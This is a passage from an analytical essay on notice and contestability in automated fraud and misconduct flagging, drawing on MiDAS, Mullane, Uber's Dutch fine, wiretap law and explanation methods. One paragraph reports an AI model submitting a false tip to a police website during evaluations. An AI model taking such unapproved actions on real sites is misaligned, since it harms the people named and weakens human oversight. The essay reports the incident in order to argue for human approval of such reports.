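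Before switching versions, the deployer should run the new version on old cases whose correct outcomes people have already checked. Suppose that on 10,000 cases the new version changes 300 verdicts, correcting 180 and getting 120 newly wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, but if 90 of the 120 new errors involve crime fiction, the update has largely rewritten the policy on fiction, and the deployer should either fix this or announce it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* looked for warning signs that take less work to check, such as the model's confidence or the distance between the old and new outputs. None worked in every setting, so a deployer can't safely test only the cases that look risky.

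Replays can also reveal that the old version penalized people wrongly, and the deployer should then lift those penalties. Prospectivity protects people from new burdens and gives no reason to preserve an old mistake. (Whether disagreement between equally good models is itself a ground for reversing a decision is a separate question about appeals.)

When an update changes what conduct is flagged, users need to know the date it takes effect and see some examples of what the new version does and doesn't flag. A grace period would help those who miss the announcement. For the first 30 days, for example, the platform could penalize conduct that both versions flag and send only a warning for conduct that only the new version flags. The drawback is that some real offenders would get a warning instead of a penalty during that month. The recidivism study suggests a similar principle, that institutions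 could resolve ambiguity between models in favor of the person they are judging.

A system's design can make changes easier to announce. *Case as Judge* proposes storing labeled precedents and having the ones most similar to a new post vote on it, with no language model deciding the result. To change the policy, the deployer relabels precedents and leaves the underlying models fixed. The deployer could date and publish every change, but users would still need help predicting which precedents the system will treat as similar to their case.

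Deployers can respond to urgent threats without waiting for a notice period. If criminals find a new way to drain customers' accounts, a bank would fail its customers by giving 30 days' warning. It can use a better detector at once, because theft was already forbidden. A new rule can also take effect immediately if its purpose is to stop harm. A platform can block a kind of message within the hour, announce the block the same day, and begin to penalize people who try to get around it. It does not need to close the accounts of people who sent such messages the week before, when they were allowed.

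Blocking can itself cause serious loss, as when an app suspends a driver "as a precaution". Such emergency measures should therefore expire after a few days unless someone reviews the case. If the driver broke no rule in force at the time, the company should pay for the lost work.

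## Telling the person, and when notice may be delayed

People can answer a flag only if they receive individual notice of it. The usual American test for adequate notice comes from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, a 1950 Supreme Court case about small trusts.

A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts in one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would stop the beneficiaries from suing the bank later for mismanaging their money. The bank announced the hearing only in a newspaper notice that did not name the beneficiaries, as state law allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this for people the bank could not trace, but not for those whose addresses it had. It held that notice has to be "reasonably calculated" to tell people about the proceeding and give them a chance to object. Justice Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process", and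 that the sender has to use a method that someone who really wanted to reach them might choose.

Under *Mullane*, adequate notice depends on the sender's effort, not the result. A deployer that writes to a customer's current address has probably done enough even if the letter gets lost, but it has not done enough if it posts a message where it has good reason to think nobody will look, even if a few people find it.

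### What a notice should contain

*Mullane* is mostly about how notice is delivered. On what a notice must say, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan drew on two cases decided after *Mullane* in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, its 2021 ruling about software that accused people of benefit fraud. The first, from 1967, requires a notice to describe the alleged misconduct "with particularity". In the second, from 1981, a contractor had lost government work over "billing irregularities" and "lack of integrity", and the judges held that the company could not tell from phrases like these what it had to answer. By that standard, an email that gives only "cyber abuse" or "unprofessional conduct" as the reason is not adequate notice.

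A usable notice covers six things. The example is an invented message to a driver whom a ride-hailing company suspects of taking a detour to raise the fare.

| What the person needs to know | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| The rule | Section 4 of the driver terms forbids lengthening a trip to increase the fare. |
| The alleged conduct | Your 6:40 p.m. trip on March 3 covered 19 miles. The usual route is 13. |
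| The evidence | We attach the GPS record. The passenger did not complain. |
| The role of automation | Software compared your route with others and flagged it. Nobody has reviewed the flag yet. |
| The consequence | If we find that you broke the rule, we will suspend your account for a week from March 17. |
| How to answer | Reply to this email or call this number by March 14. A photo of a road closure would help. |

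The evidence should include whatever favors the driver, such as the missing complaint, since he has no other way to find it. How much more the company should explain about its software is a separate question.

Notice should arrive soon after the conduct, and early enough before the penalty for the person to collect evidence. Most drivers can explain last Tuesday's detour but not one from three years ago. An in-app message will reach almost everyone who is working, but a driver the company has already locked out may be unable to open it, so the company also needs to send a text, an email or a letter. If a message bounces, the company should try another method before the deadline passes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) notes that the Supreme Court required an agency to take further reasonable steps when its certified letter about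 a tax sale came back undelivered.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS find people guilty of fraud, often without any human involvement. It worked roughly like this:

1. The software compared claims with records from employers and government agencies, and flagged apparent overpayments.
2. It issued questionnaires to the claimant and the employer.
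3. If the claimant did not reply in time, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the result was a finding of fraud.
4. The software then issued three documents together: a reason for the overpayment, the finding of fraud, and a demand for the money plus a penalty.
5. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The agency could then take the money from wages or tax refunds.

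Some of the mismatches resembled Robodebt's. According to a summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone earned income during a quarter but reported none for one or more weeks of it. A person who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March would meet that condition.

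The questionnaire gave claimants almost no specifics to respond to. It began by saying there was "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" on their claim, but never identified the question. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded in an earlier opinion that one item asked claimants to say, yes or no, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The form listed the penalties for fraud, including fines of two to four times the overpayment, and warned that the agency would decide on "available information" if they did not reply. It did not describe that information or warn that failing to reply would itself lead to a finding of fraud.

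In the 2021 ruling, Judge David Lawson wrote that the questionnaire fell "woefully" short. He thought the agency gained little or nothing by hiding its reasons and could have fixed the problem cheaply by adding a basic reason to a standard form. The later documents did explain the overpayment, for instance by naming an employer and the date the person had quit. But they arrived with the finding of fraud, and explained that finding only by asserting that the person's actions indicated an intention to mislead.

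Delivery was also poor. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, so it sent many questionnaires to people who had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. Some questionnaires never went out. Practice varied, and the four claimants who remained in the federal case by 2023 were supposed to get either an email telling them to check their accounts or a letter at their last known address. Somebody opened Patti Cahoo's account 22 times between her first questionnaire and the finding against her, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. Another of the four, Michelle Davison, called the agency in December 2014, after one of its letters came back undelivered, and gave a new address connected with a homeless shelter. About two weeks later, the agency sent a finding of fraud to that address.

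The bank in *Mullane* already had its beneficiaries' addresses. Michigan, similarly, could find people's employers and tax refunds when it wanted to collect. An agency that can trace someone's wages can usually find that person before deciding that they committed fraud.

### Treating silence as guilt

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93 percent error rate mentioned earlier comes from an early state review of only some of them. The state then went through all the findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

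| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages amount to about 44,000 mistaken findings of fraud. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, about one for every nine wrong findings that nobody had challenged. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

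A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. This distinction mattered a great deal to them because the finding of fraud exposed them to the multiplied penalties. Whether they had committed fraud depended on what they were thinking when they filled in a form. Wage records rarely show this, so the obvious place to look was the claimant's own account.

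Some simple arithmetic shows how little their silence proved. Suppose that a flagged person reads the questionnaire with probability *r*. Among those who read it, guilty people ignore it with probability *a* and innocent people with probability *b*. Silence then multiplies the odds of guilt by

(1 − *r* + *ra*) / (1 − *r* + *rb*)

Suppose 80 percent of the guilty people who read the questionnaire stay silent (*a* = 0.8), and 20 percent of the innocent people who read it do (*b* = 0.2). These assumptions are generous to the agency. In the earlier example of a million benefit claimants, 31 percent of the people flagged had broken the rule. If 95 percent of those flagged read the questionnaire, 60 percent of those who stay silent are rule-breakers. If only 20 percent read it, that share is 34 percent, and the agency has learned almost nothing. A vague questionnaire makes silence even less informative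 by raising *b*, since innocent people who don't realize they are being accused have less reason to reply.

A deployer still needs a way to close a case when the person never answers, or anyone could block a penalty by ignoring the notice. Once it has seriously tried to reach the person through more than one channel, it can reasonably decide on the evidence it already has. But it should not treat the silence as further evidence, and it should reopen the case if the person later shows that the notice never arrived.

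### The lawsuits over MiDAS

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), a settlement in one federal suit committed the agency to practices it had adopted after ending automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In *Cahoo*, another federal suit that went on for years, agency officials argued that they could not have known they were violating anyone's rights because no earlier ruling had dealt with a system like theirs. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2019, pointing out that "MiDAS did not create itself" and reasoning that officials could otherwise escape liability for unconstitutional conduct simply by using new technology.

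Four years later the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the last two officials. In 2019 it had assumed that the state cut off people's benefits with no warning, but the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had already stopped collecting when MiDAS flagged them. They lost money months or years later, after the notices and the 30 days to protest. Because no earlier case had clearly condemned that sequence, the court held that the officials were immune. It did not decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional, and the majority agreed with the dissent that the program was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

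The majority thought a person lost something when the state took the money. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, thought the loss came earlier, when the agency issued its finding, so adequate notice had to come before that. The majority was deciding whether two officials could be sued, which depends on how clear the law was at the time. The dissent seems right about what a flagged person is owed. A notice that arrives with the bill is too late to prevent the finding, and people who miss the 30-day deadline may have lost their best chance to dispute it.

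Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman*, a class action filed in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court held in July 2022 that people could sue the state for money if it violated their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The vote was four to three, and about 40,000 workers stood to benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled that October. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015, which left out those who had lost money in the system's first year (State of Michigan, 2022).

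### The fine on Uber

Michigan sent most people a questionnaire, but Uber locked drivers out without warning, according to the Dutch data-protection authority. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the August 2026 decision, which covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts, which stopped their income from Uber. It did this temporarily if it flagged possible fraud or if a driver's customer reviews were too low, and permanently if the reviews stayed low.

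The investigation grew out of complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to France's regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The 171 are only the drivers who complained, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the authority has not published the total number affected.

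The authority found breaches of Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Article 13 requires companies to tell people certain things when collecting their data, including whether they use such decisions. Uber had already been fined €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator.

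Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed each case before any permanent removal for fraud, and that it never automated permanent removals of any kind. The regulator disputes the last claim for drivers with low ratings. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber as saying it discontinued the policies "years ago", and the regulator accepts that the violations have stopped.

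These points matter more to the size of the fine than to what each driver was owed. The 126 figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. A brief suspension calls for less procedure than a permanent one, but a driver who loses three days' pay still needs to know why. Sterling reports that the software suspended some drivers because it had flagged them for taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Telling these drivers which trip was at issue would have taken Uber very little effort, and some might have cleared themselves the same day.

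Uber also could not have protected an investigation by keeping quiet after suspending the driver, because a suspended driver already knows that something is wrong. Once a penalty has begun, the deployer may still have reasons to keep its detection methods confidential, but it has hardly any reason to hide the accusation.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the GDPR deals mainly with general information, so a company could comply with it and still leave a driver guessing which trip had caused the trouble. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act has the same limitation. It applies to deployers of "high-risk" systems and contains two duties to inform people:

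- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using such a system in the workplace.
- Deployers whose systems make decisions about people, or help to make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The police follow separate rules.

The second duty applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include monitoring workers' performance and behavior, deciding whether to dismiss them, and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits. They do not include enforcing a chatbot's terms of service, so Article 26 would not entitle the crime novelist to notice.

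Both duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until then, workers and claimants in Europe have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

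Even when Article 26 applies, an employer could probably satisfy it with one memo, sent long before anybody is flagged, saying that it uses AI to monitor performance. The memo is useful, especially to workers' representatives, who can ask about error rates before the system starts. But a worker who later faces dismissal needs the dates, the evidence and a deadline for replying, and Article 26 mentions none of these.

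### Being selected for a check

It is less clear that deployers owe notice to the many people they examine but never penalize. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for staff to review. If an official looks at a selected claim for ten minutes and finds everything in order, the claimant has lost nothing and has no accusation to answer. A letter about the review would mostly cause alarm, and in cases of real fraud it would warn the claimant before the official had looked.

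Selection still matters because a model might keep choosing the same kinds of people, and they won't complain if they don't know about it. Individual letters would do little to fix this, because a claimant cannot tell from one letter whether the model is biased. The department could instead publish that it uses the model, how many claims the model selects from different groups, and how many of those turn out to be correct. Outsiders could then compare the model's choices with a random sample.

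Once a review requires something from the claimant, the department should no longer delay notice. If an official asks for bank statements, the claimant has to spend time finding them and may lose money by failing to send them. The department should tell the claimant what it wants and why, what will happen if the documents don't arrive, and that a model picked the claim. Disclosing the model's role reveals no detection method and could spare people a good deal of worry, since someone who gets an unexplained demand for records may suspect that a neighbor or a former partner has reported them.

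A pause in payments during the review and a lasting mark on the file should also trigger notice, even though they look like internal steps. While it lasts, a pause hurts a claimant as much as a penalty does. If a mark makes a later flag more likely, or counts toward a later penalty, the person needs a chance to correct it while the evidence is fresh. The person need not be told about a check that finds nothing and leads to no mark, pause or demand.

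### Reports to the police

A deployer may also report flagged conduct to the police, and it will rarely want to tell the person first. In the most serious recent case, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned the account, but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an education assistant at a nearby school, and died by suicide. Another 27 people were injured.

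In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, 정 (2026), a Korean lawyer, describes what each side has said since. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the community in April for not reporting them. Victims and their families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco that month, and survivors and school staff were among the plaintiffs who filed another thirty in September. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI on September 21 over the failure to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

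No court has decided these claims. Nobody has yet established how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. As 정 points out, a company may still have a legal duty to report conversations that fall short of its own threshold.

A ban depends on whether the user broke a rule, while a police report depends mainly on a forecast that somebody may get hurt, so the two are not points on a single scale of misconduct. The novelist might break a badly drafted rule and be no danger to anyone. Another user might say little that violates the terms but still be frightening because they mention a name and a date. The criteria that 정 proposes suit a forecast: how specific the threat is, whether it has an identifiable target, and how soon it might happen. In the column, 정 also recommends settling beforehand who makes the decision and keeping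 records that nobody can alter afterward.

The number of mistaken reports could be large. Suppose that 20 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack and reveal it in their conversations. A detector that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users would also flag about 1,000 people who are planning nothing, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. Reporting still makes sense when

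*p* > *W* / (*W* + *sL*)

where *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *W* is the harm a mistaken report does, *L* is the harm of an attack, and *s* is the chance that the police could prevent it. If *sL* is 100 times *W*, the threshold is about 1 percent, and the company should report all 1,018 people unless it can find a better way to tell them apart. Having trained staff read the conversations first should remove many of the mistakes, including most novelists.

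When lives are at stake, it can be right to report people who are probably innocent. Warning them beforehand could defeat the purpose of the report, so a delay is justified. But a lower threshold also strengthens their claim to be told later, because the police will look into more harmless people, some of whom may have a record of the report for years. A platform can also give everyone fair notice by publishing its general standard for contacting the police, which would not reveal how it finds the conversations it reports.

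In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal work. The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*).

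Nobody at Anthropic had decided to report anything, so the cause was not a referral threshold set too low. The episode shows why an organization should know what its systems send to the police, and why a person should approve each report first. Unlike Tumbler Ridge, it also suggests that whoever sends a false report should withdraw it as soon as they discover the mistake. If the report named someone, that person should hear about both the report and the withdrawal, because the police may already have acted.

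### What wiretap law requires

American law has long dealt with investigations that would fail if the suspect knew about them. The federal wiretap statute of 1968 lets the police listen to someone's calls in secret, but only with a judge's order, which lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. Within 90 days after the tapping ends, the people named in the order must receive a notice, even if the police heard nothing of interest. The notice must give the order's date, the period it covered, and whether the police intercepted anything. The government cannot use a recording at a trial unless the defendant has had the order and the application for it for at least ten days, although a judge can shorten that period.

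The statute makes secrecy temporary by default. Notice is due unless a judge postpones it for good cause, so investigators don't have to decide at the end whether the suspect deserves to know. The statute's weaknesses are that it sets no final limit on postponement and that other people whose calls the police overheard are notified only if the judge thinks justice requires it.

American banking law is much stricter about secrecy. A bank that reports a customer's transactions to the government as suspicious may not tell the customer, then or later. This protects investigations and the bank's staff, but a customer reported by mistake may never find out and so never be able to correct the error. Permanent secrecy might be tolerable if the report had no effect on the customer, but it is hard to defend if the bank also closes the account because of the same suspicion and refuses to say why.

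A deployer that wants to delay notice is usually in a weaker position than the police, since no judge has approved its secrecy. It should therefore meet at least these conditions:

1. **There is a reason specific to the case.** Telling this person now would probably endanger someone, or let them destroy evidence or move stolen money. A general worry about gaming the system is not enough.
2. **The person suffers no penalty in the meantime.** If the deployer has to block something at once to prevent harm, it gives notice of the block as soon as it takes effect, and holds back only the details that would cause the danger.
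3. **Someone outside the investigation approves the delay** and records the reason and the time.
4. **The delay has an end date.** Any extension needs a new reason, and the person gets notice at the end even if the suspicion came to nothing.
5. **The deployer preserves the evidence**, including what might clear the person, and doesn't hold it against them if their own records have disappeared during the delay.
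6. **Full notice comes before any use of the flag against the person**, and the time to answer starts on the day they receive it.

The length of the delay should depend on the danger. A bank tracing stolen money may need a few days, and a benefits agency investigating an organized ring may need several months. Requiring a new approval after ninety days seems sensible, because ordinary people soon forget details and lose records. If the deployer has sent a report to the police, it may have to ask them before giving notice, and a court order or statute may forbid it to say anything. If it can't give notice yet, it should set a date to ask again.

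Sometimes only one detail in a notice is dangerous. A passenger who reports that a driver threatened her may fear that he will come to her house. The company can tell him at once that a passenger has accused him of threatening her and what he allegedly said, while withholding her name and address. He may still be able to identify her if he carried only a few passengers that day. The company might then give the week instead of the date, which protects her better but makes it harder for him to show that he was somewhere else. If it cannot give him enough detail to respond without exposing her, it can stop matching the two of them while it investigates. It should be slower to end his work altogether over an accusation he has had no real chance to answer.

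## Explanations that help someone contest a decision

An insurance clerk who works from home claims 40 hours for a week in which monitoring software recorded 31 hours of activity on her computer. She also edited her timesheet four times. Her employer's system flags her for time fraud, and she may lose her job. Good notice would include all this and give her time to reply, but it might not explain why these facts led to a flag or how she could show that the flag is wrong.

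An explanation describes why the system reached its result. Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. It assumes the decision was right, which contestability does not. Suppose a system flags a clerk for padding her hours. If she did pad them, "claim only the hours you work" is sound recourse. But if she spent the missing hours at a training course her manager had sent her to, recourse would amount to telling her to skip courses. She needs to get the attendance list to someone who can cancel the flag.

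Suppose the system scores each week with this formula and flags any score above 0.80:

score = 0.10 + 0.06 × missing hours + 0.05 × timesheet edits

The clerk has nine missing hours and four edits, so her score is 0.10 + 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.84. This model is simple enough to check by hand, though most real models are more complicated.

### Two common kinds of explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's record that would have changed the result. Producing one takes four steps:

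1. Take the person's record and the decision it led to.
2. Choose a way to measure the distance between records, which has to settle, for example, how many edits count as much as an hour.
3. Search for the closest record that gets the opposite decision.
4. Tell the person how the two records differ.

The clerk would learn that she would not have been flagged if the gap had been 40 minutes shorter, because her score would then have been exactly 0.80. One fewer edit would also have been enough. The employer chooses how to measure distance, so it has some control over which of these changes she learns about. It can produce the explanation from the model's outputs alone, without revealing how the model works.

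A local feature attribution estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the score for records like hers. LIME, a widely used method, works like this:

1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the record, perhaps with eight to ten missing hours and three to five edits.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Fit a straight-line formula to the scores.
4. Report the weight that the formula gives each feature.

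The weights here would be 0.06 per missing hour and 0.05 per edit, so the clerk would learn that the missing hours contributed 0.54 to her score and the edits 0.20. Because the model is itself a straight-line formula, LIME recovers it exactly. It can only approximate a more complicated model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that such approximations are too unreliable to justify overturning decisions, and would limit full automation to models simple enough to trace. The clerk's model is that simple, but tracing its formula would not reveal that she was at a training course.

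### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong. They distinguish the decision a system actually makes from two standards of correctness:

- A normatively correct decision matches the fact the deployer cares about. The system should flag the clerk if she committed time fraud, and otherwise not.
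- An epistemically correct decision matches what the chosen features support. The system should flag her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of fraud among people with features *x*, and *τ* is the threshold.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the recorded features, and either may be wrong.

Suppose 85 of every 100 clerks with nine missing hours and four edits cheated. Flagging all 100 would be epistemically correct, although 15 of the flags would be normatively incorrect. If only 60 had cheated, all 100 flags would be epistemically incorrect, even those on the 60 who cheated, because the evidence wouldn't meet the employer's own standard. A guilty clerk could then successfully contest a flag on epistemic grounds, much as a court acquits when the prosecution's evidence is too weak. Normative correctness is judged only against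 the deployer's own principle, so a clerk who admits to nine idle hours but thinks nobody should lose a job over them is making a different argument.

People usually look for errors by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how the decision should work. The clerk might say that 40 minutes is too small a difference to separate fraud from honesty. If she is right, the system is wrong about either her week or a week with 40 fewer missing minutes. Her argument doesn't show which, so the decision about her week may be correct and the error may be that the system would let the other week pass.

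Feature attributions have the same limitation. The clerk may object that honest people correct their timesheets, so edits should lower the score. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right, and the fitted formula is accurate enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere around her record. But her true probability might be 0.82 instead of 0.84, and both are above the threshold. They prove a similar result for anchors, a method that looks for conditions that practically guarantee an output, such as "at least 8.5 missing hours and at least four edits".

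One of their counterexamples uses a single feature *x* between 0 and 1. The true probability of a good outcome equals *x*, and people should be accepted if it is at least 0.5. A faulty model instead estimates the probability as 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* above it, so it accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. It correctly rejects someone at 0.20. The nearest counterfactual, just above 0.25, exposes a real error, because the model accepts people there who should be rejected, but this error gives the person at 0.20 no grounds to contest their own rejection.

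They also trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such conflicts very weak signals, since most models make errors somewhere. That seems too dismissive here, because the model was correct in about 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70 percent. A bizarre explanation is a good reason to check the model, even if it may not show that this applicant deserved the loan.

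### Evidence that should overturn a flag

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a deployer's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision: equally good models that disagree, incorrect data, and overlooked facts.

Models disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the employer trains 100 models by the same process, and 62 flag the clerk while 38 do not. If the flag is accurate, the 38 are wrong about her, and if it is not, the 62 are. Either way, the process had at least a 38 percent chance of producing a model that gets her case wrong.

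That figure describes the training process and does not prove that this flag is wrong. If the 62 models that flagged her are right, so is the employer's. But unless the employer has a good reason to prefer its model, using one that cleared her would have been just as defensible, so the flag is a poor basis for a dismissal. The paper does not say how much disagreement should overturn a decision. One option is to apply the employer's own threshold, requiring at least 80 percent of the models to agree. A small sample can easily miss the disagreement, since two models drawn from this process would agree about 53 percent of the time. Even unanimity would prove little, because all 100 models could be using the same faulty record.

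Incorrect data are easier to deal with. Suppose the monitoring software lost three hours of activity during a network outage, and the IT department's log confirms it. Restoring those hours leaves six missing, which lowers the clerk's score to 0.66 and removes the flag. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let her discover this by running the model on a limited number of altered records. The employer would struggle to dispute the result, because if it doesn't trust the model, it has little basis for the flag. A smaller error might not help, since correcting for a 30-minute outage would only lower her score to 0.81. She also needs the hour-by-hour activity log, because she can't spot the outage from the weekly total of 31 hours.

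Suppose the data are accurate and 84 percent of clerks with her record cheated. She produces a signed list showing that she spent eight of the nine missing hours at the training course. If 2 percent of the guilty clerks and 40 percent of the innocent clerks with such records could produce a list like that, the odds that she cheated fall from 5.25 to 5.25 × 0.02 / 0.40, or about 0.26, and the probability falls from 84 to 21 percent. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and it is the strongest of the three kinds because it bears on what she actually did. Omega Young's hospital stay in Indiana was evidence of this kind.

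They also prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker weighs it perfectly. The proof counts all errors equally, which fits a threshold of 0.5. At 0.80, extra evidence can increase the number of errors, because the employer may let more cheats go to avoid false accusations. But it still can't increase the expected total if each false accusation counts as much as four missed cheats, as a threshold of 0.80 implies. In practice, managers weigh evidence imperfectly and people can forge attendance lists, so someone has to call the course instructor to check.

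### Opening a case and winning it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, triggering a review, which gives counterfactual explanations a larger role.

Counterfactuals are especially useful for showing that a model used a forbidden feature. Suppose a different model also gave the clerk 0.84, but would have given her 0.72 if her record had not shown a disability accommodation. Huang and Grote would accept this as grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the flag. Freiesleben and colleagues might still classify the flag as epistemically correct, because they leave ethical objections such as discrimination to other work.

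However, the employer could tell her only that one fewer edit would have avoided the flag, which may also be true. Testing every combination of three forbidden features takes seven counterfactuals, and testing every combination of five takes 31. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of queries, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. For simple data errors, they think it is more efficient to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

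*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "evidentiary rights" that rely less on professional help. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to the model version that made it, and could run up to 50 tests on it. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past the cutoff of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. If it had not kept the original model, the presumption would favor the applicant.

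Stewart would give direct access in employment cases. In fraud detection, where gaming is a greater concern, Stewart would allow only mediated access, for instance through licensed representatives. The clerk's case involves both employment and fraud detection, so it is unclear which kind of access she would get.

| | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a suspicious counterfactual | Reveals an error nearby, which is too little for reversal | Can trigger a review, and can support revocation if it exposes a forbidden feature | Gives grounds for appeal and makes the deployer justify the difference |
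| Who tests the model | The person, mainly to try corrected data | The person, ideally with a case worker | The person, or an intermediary in fraud cases |
| Disagreement among equally good models | A ground for reversal | Not developed, though uncertainty can help a person's case | Not a separate ground |

Much of this disagreement disappears if a modest clue can open a review but a reversal requires evidence about the person's own case. The papers still differ over who has to find that evidence once the clue appears. Stewart's answer seems better for a dismissal, because the employer has the model and the logs and imposes the loss.

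Stewart's empirical evidence is less convincing. In a survey of 168 legal disputes, people with access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it won one of 11. Among those with access, the success rate was between 92 and 94 percent however good their explanation was. Stewart does not claim that access caused the wins, since lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove. One person did all the coding, and the counts are inconsistent. Another table lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11. The text also describes disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as lost despite access, but the case list records no access in any of them.

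The survey also includes six cases against platforms, all of which the plaintiffs lost. Stewart codes the plaintiffs as having full access to evidence and attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. "Full access" seems generous, because courts dismissed the suits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Section 230 also doesn't explain the loss in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided under anti-terrorism law. Evidence is little use to someone with no legal claim, but these suits were mostly over content that platforms had carried or recommended, and some were brought by victims of terrorism or their families. We can learn little from them about users whose accounts a platform has flagged.

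### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write its own explanation. If the employer gave a model the clerk's timesheet, activity log and messages, it might return a flag with the reason "nine hours claimed without activity". This reason would be easier to understand than a list of weights, but it may not be what produced the flag. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that caused the output.

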